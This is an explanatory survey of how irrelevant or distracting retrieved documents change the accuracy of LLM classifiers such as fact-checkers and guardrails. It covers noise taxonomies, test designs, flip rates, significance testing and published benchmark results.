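# How irrelevant retrieved documents affect the accuracy of language-model classifiers

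## What is a retrieval-fed classifier, and what counts as irrelevant material?

A retrieval-fed classifier looks up documents about an item and then has a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text, pick one label for the item from a fixed set. Fact-checking systems of this type label a claim true or false, content filters label a message safe or unsafe, and search tools label a document relevant or not relevant to a question. The broader technique of giving a language model retrieved documents along with its task is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Engineers use it because a model's training data is incomplete and goes out of date. But a search also returns documents that don't help in choosing the label, often more of them than helpful ones, and the model may receive them all. Much of the research on the effects of these extra documents comes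 from question answering, where the model writes a short free-form answer, and work on classifiers borrows most of its vocabulary from that field.

### From a claim to a label

An invented claim might read, "The Calder Street swimming pool in Northby closed for good in 2021." It would be false if the pool had shut that autumn for roof repairs and reopened in the spring.

The builders of the system first cut their document collection (the corpus) into passages of perhaps a hundred to a few hundred words. When a claim comes in, the search component, or retriever, scores every passage. A sparse retriever scores a passage by the words it shares with the claim. A dense retriever uses a neural network to turn the claim *q* and each passage *d* into lists of numbers and takes their dot product, *s*(*q*, *d*) = *q* · *d*, so that a passage about "the baths" can match a claim about a "swimming pool".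 A program pastes the *k* passages with the highest scores (the top-k) into a prompt with the claim and some instructions, and the model replies with a label. Irrelevant material gets in because both kinds of score measure how much a passage resembles the claim, not whether it settles the claim.

*Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tests a very simple retrieval-fed classifier. Its dataset, RAGuard, pairs 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates with posts from the forum site Reddit, and uses verdicts from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The model is given the role of an expert fact-checker, two solved examples, and a warning that the context is "NOT ALWAYS relevant or correct". It receives either the top document or the top five, and must answer only TRUE or FALSE. Any reply in another format counts as an error.

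*AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) describes a much larger system, which won a 2025 competition in automated fact-checking. Its retriever finds the 40 passages nearest to the claim, and a second step keeps 10 of them, giving closeness to the claim three times the weight of variety. The system then adds the neighbouring text to each passage, so the prompt can hold about 60,000 characters, or about 33 pages. In a single call, the model writes up to ten questions and answers about the claim, then rates four verdicts from 1 to 5: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. The program takes the verdict with the highest rating. These four labels let the model abstain when the documents are poor, which RAGuard's TRUE-or-FALSE format does not allow.

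A retrieval-fed classifier can assign a wrong label even when the search found the right evidence. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, separates three failures in question answering: the retriever misses the evidence, the program drops it while fitting documents into a limited prompt, or the model receives it and still answers wrongly. Irrelevant documents can contribute to the second failure by taking up space in the prompt, and to the third by appearing alongside the evidence.

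*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that better retrieval would not have fixed. The claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have done for the country's prosperity. The retriever found the sentence that refutes it, and the model's written reasoning ended in "refuted", but its verdict was "supported". An automatic check then found no passage supporting that verdict and changed it to "not enough information".

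### Why a wider search brings in more junk

The retriever's recall is the share of all the useful documents in the corpus that it returns, and its precision is the share of the returned documents that are useful.

Suppose the corpus holds four documents that help to settle the swimming-pool claim, and two of them are in the top 5. Recall is 2/4, or 50%, and precision is 2/5, or 40%. The builder raises *k* from 5 to 20 to find more of the evidence, which adds one useful document and fourteen that don't help. Recall rises to 3/4, or 75%, but precision falls to 3/20, or 15%. If all the other documents in the prompt are irrelevant, the noise ratio (the share of documents in the prompt that are irrelevant) rises from 60% to 85%.

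As the textbook chapter from Stanford NLP explains, recall can never fall when the retriever returns more documents, but precision usually does. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) attributes the drop in precision to the small number of relevant documents for any one query. If the corpus holds *R* relevant documents and the retriever returns a larger number, *k*, then at least 1 − *R*/*k* of what it returns will be irrelevant, even if the retriever is flawless. For a claim with one relevant passage and a *k* of 10, that is at least 90%.

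Raising *k* can help because the model cannot use gold evidence, the text that settles the label, unless the retriever returns it. Some claims also need several passages at once. Pavlíček and colleagues construct the example "The founder of Acme was born in France." Verifying it requires a passage on who founded Acme (Mira), another on where Mira was born (Alder), and a third placing Alder in France. The third passage shares no content word with the claim except the name of the country, so it may rank low.

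Claims like this also show why it matters what a paper means by "recall". *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (Leto, Bhati et al., 2024) defines recall@k as the percentage of gold passages found in the top *k*. Muthyam reports Hit@k, which counts a success if any passage from the right source appears. A retriever that found only the passage about Mira founding Acme would score 33% on recall@k, but 100% on Hit@k if each of the three sources counted as a right one.

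### One prompt, or one document at a time

The systems above put all the documents into one prompt and produce one label. Other systems show the model the query and one document at a time. The model answers yes or no for each document, and the program passes on only the accepted ones. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of systems that search and write reports, uses the term "point-wise" for methods that score each candidate independently.

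In *LLM-Assisted Pseudo-Relevance Feedback* (2026), an ordinary word-matching search retrieves the top *k* documents, and the model labels each one 1 (relevant) or 0 (not relevant). The program keeps the documents labelled 1, adds terms from them to the original query, and ranks the documents again. Other systems could instead send the accepted documents to a fact-checking prompt, so that the yes-or-no stage filters the input to the one-prompt design.

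Irrelevant documents can cause different errors in the two designs. With a shared prompt, seventeen irrelevant documents may change how the model reads the three relevant ones and lead it to mislabel the claim. With separate judgements, the irrelevant documents cannot affect how the model judges the relevant ones during filtering, but each is another document it could wrongly accept.

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of that kind of filter. Stanford NLP points out that normally over 99.9% of a collection is irrelevant to a query, so a system that rejects everything would score very high accuracy. Even within the top 20 results of the swimming-pool search, rejecting every document would be right 17 times out of 20 but would leave the fact-checker with no documents to read.

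### Random, distracting and misleading documents

An irrelevant document is any retrieved document that does not help to settle the label. There are two kinds.

A random document is drawn from the corpus without regard to the claim. For the swimming pool claim, it might be a passage on seabirds: "Puffins return to the same burrow each spring and lay a single egg." A working retriever should seldom put this passage in its top 5, so random documents mostly enter prompts because experimenters add them.

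A distractor is an irrelevant document on the same topic: "The Calder Street pool opened in 1936. It has six lanes and a tiled viewing gallery, and the Northby swimming club trained there for decades." This document has the right names and subject but no evidence about whether the pool closed for good. Retrievers rank documents by resemblance, so they can be expected to return irrelevant documents of this sort. Some papers call distractors "hard negatives". According to *MUDDLE* (2026), a benchmark on finding the right document among look-alikes, that term comes from the training of dense retrievers, for which engineers collect such documents as examples.

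A misleading document leads the reader towards the wrong label. For example, a resident might have posted in October 2021: "They've drained Calder Street and put a chain on the doors. That's the last pool in Northby gone." The details about the water and the chain may be true, but the conclusion is wrong, and a model that accepts it will label the false claim true. Because the post bears on the claim, it is not irrelevant and does not count towards the noise ratio. Of the 16,331 documents in RAGuard, 16.4% support the correct verdict, 72.5% are on topic but uninformative, and 11.1% mislead. A prompt with that mix would have a precision of about 16% and a noise ratio of about 73%, with the remaining 11% counted in neither.

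These kinds are not sharply separated. Leto and colleagues treat the difference between distractors and random documents as a matter of degree. They rank every document in the corpus by similarity to the question, divide the ranking into ten bins and draw from each. Whether a document is distracting or misleading depends on the reader. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4 each post as its only context and labeled the post misleading if GPT-4 then got the verdict wrong, so their label describes an effect on a model rather than a property that any human would see. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) includes passages that fall between distracting and misleading, such as one that gives a different answer for a hypothetical situation, or one that mentions a wrong answer only to negate it.

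The terminology is inconsistent across papers. In *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024), "noise" mainly means random documents. *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (Fang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) applies "retrieval noise" to all three kinds, and *NOVA* (2026) has a very similar scheme. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024) lists seven types of noise, including questions with a false premise, which have nothing to do with relevance. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) includes irrelevant chat histories. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) calls on-topic passages without the answer "misleading", while Zeng and colleagues call nearly the same thing "unrelated".

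| Work | Random document | Distractor | Misleading document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuconasu and colleagues | random | distracting | – |
| Fang and colleagues | irrelevant retrieval noise | relevant retrieval noise | counterfactual retrieval noise |
| *NOVA* | irrelevant noise | relevant noise | counterfactual |
| *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* | semantic noise | supportive noise | counterfactual noise |
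| Lee and colleagues | random document | hard negative | – |
| Gao and colleagues | random | hard distractor | – |
| Zeng and colleagues | random | unrelated | misleading |

The passages in the last column also differ from one another. "Counterfactual" passages contain false statements, whereas RAGuard's misleading posts rarely contain an outright falsehood and mislead through framing and omission. A figure for "the effect of noise" could therefore come from passages about puffins, the history of the pool or the chain on the doors, so comparing two such figures requires checking which kind each experiment used.

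### Three accuracies to keep apart

To measure how irrelevant documents affect accuracy, an experimenter needs the model's accuracy on the same items with no documents (the no-context baseline), with gold evidence only, and with gold evidence plus irrelevant documents. Fang and colleagues test all three conditions for question answering. Other papers call the no-context baseline "closed-book" or "zero-context", and *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) calls it "claim-only".

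A classifier's accuracy without retrieved documents, its no-context baseline, can be high because random guessing gets balanced true-or-false labels right half the time, whereas it almost never produces a correct free-text answer. When the labels are imbalanced, always guessing the most common one does even better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) uses an English set in which 181 of 190 claims are labeled "refuted", so a program that always answers "refuted" would be right on 95% of them.

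For the gold-only condition, Shah starts from professional fact-checkers' articles and uses a language model to remove every sentence that reveals the verdict, since the classifier could otherwise copy the label instead of inferring it from the evidence.

The condition with irrelevant documents is the easiest to get wrong, because adding irrelevant text and replacing evidence with it are different experiments. Gao and colleagues always keep the gold passage in the prompt, hold the total length fixed and vary only the remaining text. Muthyam replaces each retrieved passage with a random one at a set probability of 10, 20 or 30%, and one of Shah's tests replaces sentences of the evidence with random sentences. Either kind of replacement can remove the gold evidence. A live search may also fail to return it in the top 5. If accuracy then falls below the gold-only figure, the cause may be the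 irrelevant text, the missing evidence, or both.

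## How is the damage to a classifier measured?

Researchers measure the damage by putting irrelevant documents into a classifier's prompt and counting the wrong labels. They run several versions of this experiment, and a fall in accuracy means something different in each.

### Appending, replacing and fixing the length

The simplest way to measure the damage is to add irrelevant documents to a classifier's input and see whether its label changes. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) does this with guardrails, which are models that label a user's message or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. Each guardrail labels the message by itself, then labels it again with five Wikipedia passages attached. The passages are harmless and the message is the same, so the correct label doesn't change. The test removes nothing from the prompt, so missing evidence cannot explain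 a changed label.

But the passages also make the prompt longer. Each has at least 1,000 characters, so five can take up far more of the prompt than a one-sentence message. To test whether the amount of added text or its topic matters, She and colleagues vary the number of passages from one to ten and, in another test, attach random passages.

Adding retrieved documents also changes the prompt's wording, because the documents come inside a template with its own instructions, and this alone can change the labels. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), where a language model labels scientific questions, two runs with an identical prompt agreed at 0.91 or better, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning lowered agreement to 0.68. A careful test that appends documents to the prompt would therefore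 include a run with the template and no documents.

The second design replaces documents instead of adding them. Muthyam, for example, replaces some passages with random ones. The number of passages stays fixed, so the prompt length hardly changes, but replacement also removes some of the evidence. At the highest replacement rate, 30%, about three in ten prompts with a single gold passage lose it.

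In the question-answering results, exact-match accuracy fell from 42.1% to 33.9% between the 10% and 30% settings, but the share of prompts containing the answer also fell, from 67.2% to 54.1%. Dividing accuracy by that share gives about 63% in both settings. If the model rarely answers correctly when the passage is missing (the prompt tells it to reply "NOT_FOUND" in that case), the lost evidence accounts for the whole drop. Replacement imitates a worsening retriever fairly well, but it is a poor test of whether irrelevant text confuses the model because it also removes evidence.

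Gao and colleagues avoid both problems by fixing the prompt's length and keeping the gold passage. They fill the rest of the prompt, up to 128,000 tokens (word fragments), with passages of 100 to 150 tokens each. A share *p* of this filler consists of distractors, and the remainder is either random Wikipedia text or a few repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky. Raising *p* changes only the kind of filler. The noise ratio barely changes because nearly all of the prompt is irrelevant whatever the value of *p*.

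That design can't show how much adding irrelevant text hurts the classifier in the first place, because even the prompt with no distractors is very long. So Gao and colleagues also run the reverse experiment, in which they hold the mix of filler constant and shrink the prompt from 131,000 tokens to 27,000.

### Points, percentages and extra errors

If accuracy is *A*₀ before the change and *A*₁ after it, the loss in percentage points is *A*₀ − *A*₁ and the relative loss is (*A*₀ − *A*₁)/*A*₀. The drop in accuracy that Muthyam reports, from 42.1% to 33.9%, is 8.2 points, or 19% in relative terms.

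When a classifier is accurate, the absolute and relative losses in accuracy are close together, and both can make the damage look small. If accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, the absolute loss is 2 percentage points and the relative loss is 2.2%, but errors rise by 20%, from 100 to 120 per thousand items.

Relative loss can also understate the damage because it ignores the accuracy that guessing would achieve. On balanced true-or-false labels, where guessing is right half the time, a fall from 60% to 55% is a relative loss of about 8%, but it halves the classifier's advantage over guessing. The safest practice is to report the loss in percentage points alongside both accuracies.

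The choice of baseline can determine whether the measured effect is a loss or a gain. Suppose a fact-checker scores 70% with no documents, 90% with gold evidence only, and 82% with gold evidence plus irrelevant documents. The irrelevant documents lower its score by 8 points compared with gold evidence only, but retrieval as a whole still raises it by 12 points compared with no documents.

### Counting the labels that change

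Accuracy compares totals. A flip rate compares the two labels for each item. Write *g*(*x*) for the label that the classifier gives item *x* alone, *g*(*x*⁺) for its label once documents are attached, and *l*(*x*) for the correct label. For *N* items, She and colleagues define:

- flip rate = (number of items with *g*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*⁺)) / *N*
- negative flip: *g*(*x*) = *l*(*x*) but *g*(*x*⁺) ≠ *l*(*x*), so right becomes wrong
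- positive flip: *g*(*x*) ≠ *l*(*x*) but *g*(*x*⁺) = *l*(*x*), so wrong becomes right
- negative flip ratio = negative flips / all flips

The flip rate, defined in the first line, does not depend on the correct label *l*(*x*), so She and colleagues could compute it for 54,179 chatbot replies that nobody had labeled. The flip rate also limits how much accuracy a classifier can lose, since one that changes 1% of its labels can lose at most 1 percentage point.

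The flip rate can't show that any damage happened, because the changes might all be corrections. She and colleagues therefore labeled 150 of the flips by hand and found that 64% were negative flips. A low flip rate doesn't make a classifier good either, since a guardrail that calls everything safe never flips.

Flip rates need more careful interpretation in fact-checking than in safety labeling, because the documents retrieved for fact-checking are supposed to change some labels. A flip rate of zero would mean that retrieval was pointless. The flip rate indicates a lack of robustness only when the experimenter knows that the added documents are irrelevant. With more than two labels, an item can also move from one wrong label to another, which counts as a flip but is neither positive nor negative.

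### A worked example

Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels for each of 1,000 items and gets 900 right without documents. Adding documents turns 60 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right.

| | Right with documents | Wrong with documents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without documents | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Wrong without documents | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

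Accuracy can fall by only 2 points, from 90% to 88%, while 10% of the labels change, if some changes fix errors and others introduce them. This also happens in real systems. In a question-answering test in *RouteDRAG* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a more elaborate search procedure fixed 3.09% of the answers and broke 2.09%, for a net gain of 1.00 point.

Could the 2-point fall be luck? McNemar's test answers this using only the items whose correctness changed. If the documents were as likely to fix an answer as to break one, the 100 changes should split about evenly. With *b* negative and *c* positive flips, the test statistic is

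(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (60 − 40)² / 100 = 4.0

which corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.046. In other words, a split at least this uneven would turn up by chance about 5% of the time.

That is right at the conventional threshold of 0.05, so whether the difference counts as significant depends on the version of the test. The exact version gives 0.057. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions across 9,595 scenarios and advised against the exact one because it misses too many real differences. They favoured the mid-*p* version, which gives 0.046 here and had a false-alarm rate that never exceeded 5% in their scenarios.

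The same 2-point loss can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many labels changed. Twenty negative flips and no positive ones would give a statistic of 20, which is close to conclusive. With 210 negative flips and 190 positive ones, the statistic would be 1, which is not unusual.

A test that ignores the pairing discards this information. If the 90% and the 88% came from two separate sets of 1,000 items, the *p*-value would be about 0.15, because one set might have been harder. Using the same items in both conditions rules out that explanation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with 164 programming problems and models near 50% accuracy. The smallest detectable difference is 11 percentage points with an unpaired comparison, 8 with a paired one, and between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging over repeated runs.

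Even with pairing, a test of 1,000 items would detect a 2-point loss in accuracy only about half the time if the documents changed 10% of labels. Detecting the loss 80% of the time would take roughly 2,000 items.

### Separating the documents from the dice

Some labels change between runs even when the prompt is the same. Language models usually pick their words partly at random. Setting the "temperature" to 0 should make them always pick the most likely word, but in practice it only reduces the variation. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* found that 3 to 7% of labels differed between identical runs at temperature 0. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) ran a classifier of software tests three times per set-up, and the runs disagreed on 0 to 25% of the labels.

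A classifier's verdicts on individual items can change between runs even when its average stays stable. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a set of 18 flawed items that models should reject. Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected 9 of them in one run and 8 in the next, but gave the same verdict in both runs on only 11. If someone had added documents before the second run, the seven changes would have looked like a 39% flip rate caused by the documents.

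Random changes of this kind go in both directions about equally, so they don't change the expected accuracy, but they make the test less sensitive and raise the flip rate. If the classifier in the worked example changes 5% of its labels on a rerun with nothing changed, then perhaps half of its 100 flips are unrelated to the documents.

Noise can be measured with a comparison in which the true effect is known to be zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same unaltered model. For a classifier that uses retrieved documents, the equivalent is to run it twice without documents and treat the share of labels that change between the runs as the noise floor.

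Repeating each run also makes the labels more stable. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) runs every setup three times on 428 software issues, takes the majority label for each issue, and applies McNemar's test to the results.

Three votes may be too few for close calls. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models choose repeatedly between pairs of similarly good answers. On average, it took 11 votes for the majority to match the verdict of 50 runs 95% of the time. Wang argues that voting also changes what the test measures. A model with a 60% chance of being right on each question would approach 100% accuracy with enough votes. If the deployed system calls the model once per item, the average accuracy of the separate runs describes it better.

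The choice of irrelevant documents also adds random variation to the results. Muthyam's model chooses words deterministically, so the small spread across three repeats comes from which passages the program happened to replace. She and colleagues draw five different sets of random documents for every message. The five results for one message are not independent, so counting them as separate items would exaggerate the certainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses several paraphrases of each question and handles the similar problem this creates by resampling whole questions when it estimates the error.

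### Three measures of retrieval robustness

*Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) defines measures for question answering that work equally well for classification. Let *f*(*q*, *k*, *o*) be 1 if the model is right on item *q* with *k* documents in order *o*, and 0 if it is wrong. Without documents, this is written *f*(*q*, 0).

The no-degradation rate is the share of all combinations of item, number of documents and document order for which *f*(*q*, *k*, *o*) ≥ *f*(*q*, 0). With right-or-wrong scoring, it is 1 minus the share of negative flips, or 94% in the worked example. Items that the model already got wrong can't lower the rate, so it makes weak models look more robust than they are. Dividing the 60 negative flips by the 900 answers that were originally right gives a loss of 6.7%, which is easier to compare across models.

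Retrieval size robustness measures how often results get no worse as *k*, the number of retrieved documents, grows. Cao and colleagues use 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 documents. Each size after the first passes if its result is at least as good as the result at every smaller size, and the measure is the share of passes. An item that is right at 5, wrong at 10 and right from 25 onwards passes at four of the five sizes, while an item that is right only at 5 passes at none.

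Retrieval order robustness is the average over items of 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of *f* when the same documents appear in different orders. With the three orders in the study (original, reversed and shuffled), an item scores 1 if all three results agree and about 0.06 if one differs.

An item that the model always gets wrong earns full marks on all three measures, so they are only useful next to plain accuracy.

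### The arms a pipeline owner needs

For a fact-checker or similar system, five test conditions, or arms, are enough to tell the main causes apart.

| Arm | Documents in the prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No context, run twice | None | Sets the baseline and shows how many labels change by themselves |
| Gold only | The passages that settle the label | Shows what the model can do with clean evidence |
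| Gold plus distractors | The same gold passages and irrelevant ones from the system's own retriever | Shows the cost of irrelevant text when set against gold only |
| Gold plus filler | The same gold passages, padded with neutral text to the length of the previous arm | Separates the effect of length from that of content |
| Live retrieval | Whatever the retriever returns | Shows what users get, including the cost of missing evidence |

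Every arm should use the same items and instructions, and the owner should keep each item's label from each run, because averages don't show which labels flipped. A safety filter needs fewer arms because the message itself is the gold evidence. The owner can test the message alone (twice), with retrieved documents, and with filler of the same length.

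## How much accuracy do fact-checking classifiers lose?

In published tests, irrelevant text has lowered the accuracy of fact-checking classifiers by between zero and about 50 percentage points. The results vary partly because the tests are designed differently. Some researchers fill the prompt with results from a live search, while others keep the gold evidence in the prompt and surround it with irrelevant text. All the figures below come from models released in 2025 or earlier.

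### Political claims checked against Reddit

RAGuard pairs political claims with Reddit posts. For each claim, Zeng and colleagues searched the whole collection of posts and gave the model either the closest one or the closest five. In a separate condition, they skipped the search and gave it only posts they had labeled misleading.

| Model | Accuracy with no documents (%) | One retrieved post | Five retrieved posts | Misleading posts only |
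|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 56.9 | 52.7 | 49.7 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 36.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 | 30.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 33.4 |

All eight models did worse with retrieved posts than without them. The average loss was 3.4 points with one post and 4.6 with five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored highest without posts, lost 4.4 and 5.9 points. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers, lost 3.1 points with one post and 12.2 with five. OpenAI's o4-mini, also a reasoning model, lost less than 1 point in both cases. Llama 3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and o4-mini scored higher with five posts than with one.

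Zeng and colleagues report no error bars. With 2,648 claims and an accuracy near 65%, the 95% margin on each figure is about 1.8 points either way, so the smallest losses in the table could be due to chance. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, since all 16 comparisons go in the same direction. The prompts may account for a little of the loss, because only the version with posts includes a warning that the context could be irrelevant or wrong, and Zeng and colleagues didn't test the warning without posts.

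### How much of the RAGuard loss is due to irrelevance?

Most of the posts (72.5%) are on topic but uninformative, but the search also returned misleading posts, which may explain part of the loss. The top post was misleading for 21.3% of claims, and the top five included at least one misleading post for 44.8%.

Misleading posts could account for the entire one-post loss in seven of the eight models, with supporting posts offsetting part of their effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 38.5 points lower with misleading posts than with no documents. If it fell by the same amount on the 21.3% of claims whose top post was misleading, its overall accuracy would drop by 0.213 × 38.5 = 8.2 points. Its actual loss with one post was 4.4 points. The same calculation also gives more than the actual loss for the other models, except OLMo-1B, the smallest. The estimate is rough because claims that attract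 misleading posts may be harder to begin with.

Missing evidence helps explain why retrieval brought so few gains to offset the harm. Only 36.1% of the claims have a supporting post linked to them, so for most claims the search had little chance of finding gold evidence. Missing evidence alone can't push accuracy below the no-context baseline, where the model has no evidence either.

Accuracy drops sharply on misleading posts partly because a post was labeled misleading only if it had already led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict. A classifier that followed every such post would score close to zero, so scores of 27 to 46% suggest that the models did not always do so.

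The labels reflect more than GPT-4's quirks, though. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash relabeled a sample of the posts, and their agreement with GPT-4 on which posts support and which mislead was 0.79 and 0.65, respectively (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, also lost fewer points on the misleading posts than any other model except OLMo-1B.

RAGuard lacks a full set of results with unrelated posts only. Its appendix gives only one such result, in which unrelated posts lower Llama 3's accuracy from 61.1% to 50.2%, about the level of guessing. The 61.1% matches Llama 3's score when Zeng and colleagues supplied posts of all three types linked to the claim, not its no-context baseline of 62.5%.

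These numbers are hard to reconcile. If the mixed condition showed the model one post at a time, in the proportions of the whole collection, unrelated posts would contribute 0.725 × 50.2 = 36.4 points to the total and misleading ones 0.111 × 36.8 = 4.1. Even if every supporting post led to a correct verdict, they would add only 16.4, for a total of 56.9%, which is less than the reported 61.1%. The 61.1% and 50.2% figures must therefore come from different set-ups, and Zeng and colleagues describe the mixed condition in one place as supplying a single document and in another as supplying all of them. The 11-point drop is some evidence that unrelated posts reduce accuracy, but a poor estimate of how much.

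In one of their worked examples, however, GPT-4o kept its correct verdict on a false claim when it received five unrelated posts, but not when it received a misleading one.

### Corrective RAG on the same claims

Zeng and colleagues also tested Corrective RAG, a published remedy in which a small evaluator model scores how relevant the retrieved documents are. If the evaluator's confidence is low, the system searches the web and can add the results to the original documents.

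On RAGuard, Corrective RAG lowered Llama 2's score from 50.6% with no documents to 37.2%. The web search ran in 70.1% of cases, and Zeng and colleagues argue that it mostly added noise because general sources such as Wikipedia contain little that would settle detailed political claims. A more basic problem is that the evaluator checks for relevance, so it isn't designed to reject misleading posts, which are relevant by definition.

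The experiment doesn't establish that the correction itself lowered Llama 2's accuracy. That would require a run with the same posts but without the correction, and the published comparison includes only a run with no documents. The 37% score is also well below the 50% expected from guessing on balanced true-or-false labels. Either the documents led the model to wrong verdicts, or many of its replies were in the wrong format, which this benchmark counts as errors.

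### When retrieval helps

Retrieval can also raise accuracy on claims from the same fact-checking organisation. In *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025) tested four Llama models on 17,856 PolitiFact claims, giving them the top ten web search results for each claim. They excluded well-known fact-checking sites and any result that mentioned words such as "debunk", to keep published verdicts out of the prompt.

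| Model | Accuracy with no documents (%) | With ten web results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.4 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.4 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.7 | 73.4 |

These results are for two labels, but all four models also improved when they chose among three or five degrees of truth. The ten search results were in the search engine's own order, with no further filtering, so some were probably irrelevant. The useful results outweighed any harm from the irrelevant ones.

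The study differs from RAGuard most obviously in its documents, which came from the open web rather than a single forum. But some of the web results may have made the task too easy. For a claim by the New York Times editorial board, one result reported that the newspaper had later issued a correction saying the link it had alleged did not exist, which is nearly the verdict itself. The study also had no gold-only condition, so it doesn't measure how much higher accuracy would have been without the irrelevant results.

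*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* reports that adding poor search results to the prompt made Llama models less accurate than they were with the claim alone. The test used its ClimateCheck dataset, which matches social-media posts about the climate with a collection of 394,269 scientific abstracts. A standard word-matching search found only 6.5% of the relevant abstracts in its top 5 results and 18% in its top 20. Classifiers trained on the claims without any evidence were more accurate than the Llama models in either condition, reaching 62%, which suggests that some labels can be predicted from the wording of the claims.

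Replacing the retrieved evidence with gold evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points across the models tested. That gain comes from both removing irrelevant documents and restoring evidence that the search had missed.

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) compares models given no documents with models given three, six or nine selected ones. According to its full title, models need curated context even when they reason at length or can search the web.

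### Gold evidence surrounded by filler

In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between "supports" and "refutes" for claims from HOVER, FEVEROUS and ClimateFEVER. Every prompt contained all the gold evidence for the claim, joined into one block and placed within unrelated text. They tested the block at 11 evenly spaced depths, from the start of the prompt to the end, in prompts of about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. Each model was tested on all 44 combinations of depth and length.

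The table shows percent accuracy under three conditions: the claim alone, the claim with its evidence and no filler, and the claim with its evidence placed 80% of the way through the filler. Accuracy did not always fall as prompts got longer, so the last condition is shown as a range from the worst prompt length to the best.

| Model | FEVEROUS: claim only | Evidence only | Evidence in filler | ClimateFEVER: claim only | Evidence only | Evidence in filler |
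|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 76 | 47–59 | 72 | 80 | 42–67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62 | 82 | 53–63 | 75 | 79 | 33–44 |
| Qwen3 8B | 61 | 81 | 53–66 | 79 | 83 | 33–47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 64 | 82 | 73–82 | 82 | 85 | 70–77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62 | 82 | 70–83 | 83 | 84 | 44–65 |

Irrelevant text can reduce a classifier's accuracy almost to chance. On FEVEROUS, Qwen2.5 7B scored 62% from the claim alone and 82% with the evidence. When irrelevant filler brought the prompt to 16,000 tokens and the evidence was 20% to 70% of the way through, it scored 51 or 52%. Guessing would score 50%, because the claims are evenly divided between the two labels. The filler erased the 20 points that the evidence had added and most of the 12 points by which the model had beaten guessing without evidence. With the evidence at the beginning or end of the prompt, it scored between 67 and 76%, depending on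 the prompt's length.

The ClimateFEVER results are worse. When the evidence that settles the claim was 80% of the way through the prompt, all five models were less accurate at every prompt length than when they were given the claim alone. The largest drop, for Qwen3 8B, was from 83% to 33%.

A score of 33% on a two-label task is too low to be random guessing. Bernardelle and colleagues' precision and recall figures imply that about 28% of the ClimateFEVER claims carry the rarer label. A model that gave every claim that label would score 28%, so the two small Qwen models may have been giving it to almost every claim. If so, the filler biased the verdicts toward one label, and an experimenter could detect this by counting how often the model used each label.

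Qwen3 32B was the steadiest model. On FEVEROUS, it scored at least 70% at every depth and length, against 64% from the claim alone, and in many of the longest prompts it scored as well as it did without filler. On the other two datasets, it fell below its claim-only baseline when the evidence was 80% of the way through the prompt. It scored 70 to 77% on ClimateFEVER, against 82% from the claim alone, and 54 to 57% on HOVER, against 64%. Bernardelle and colleagues describe the model as staying above this baseline at every depth, but that is true only of FEVEROUS.

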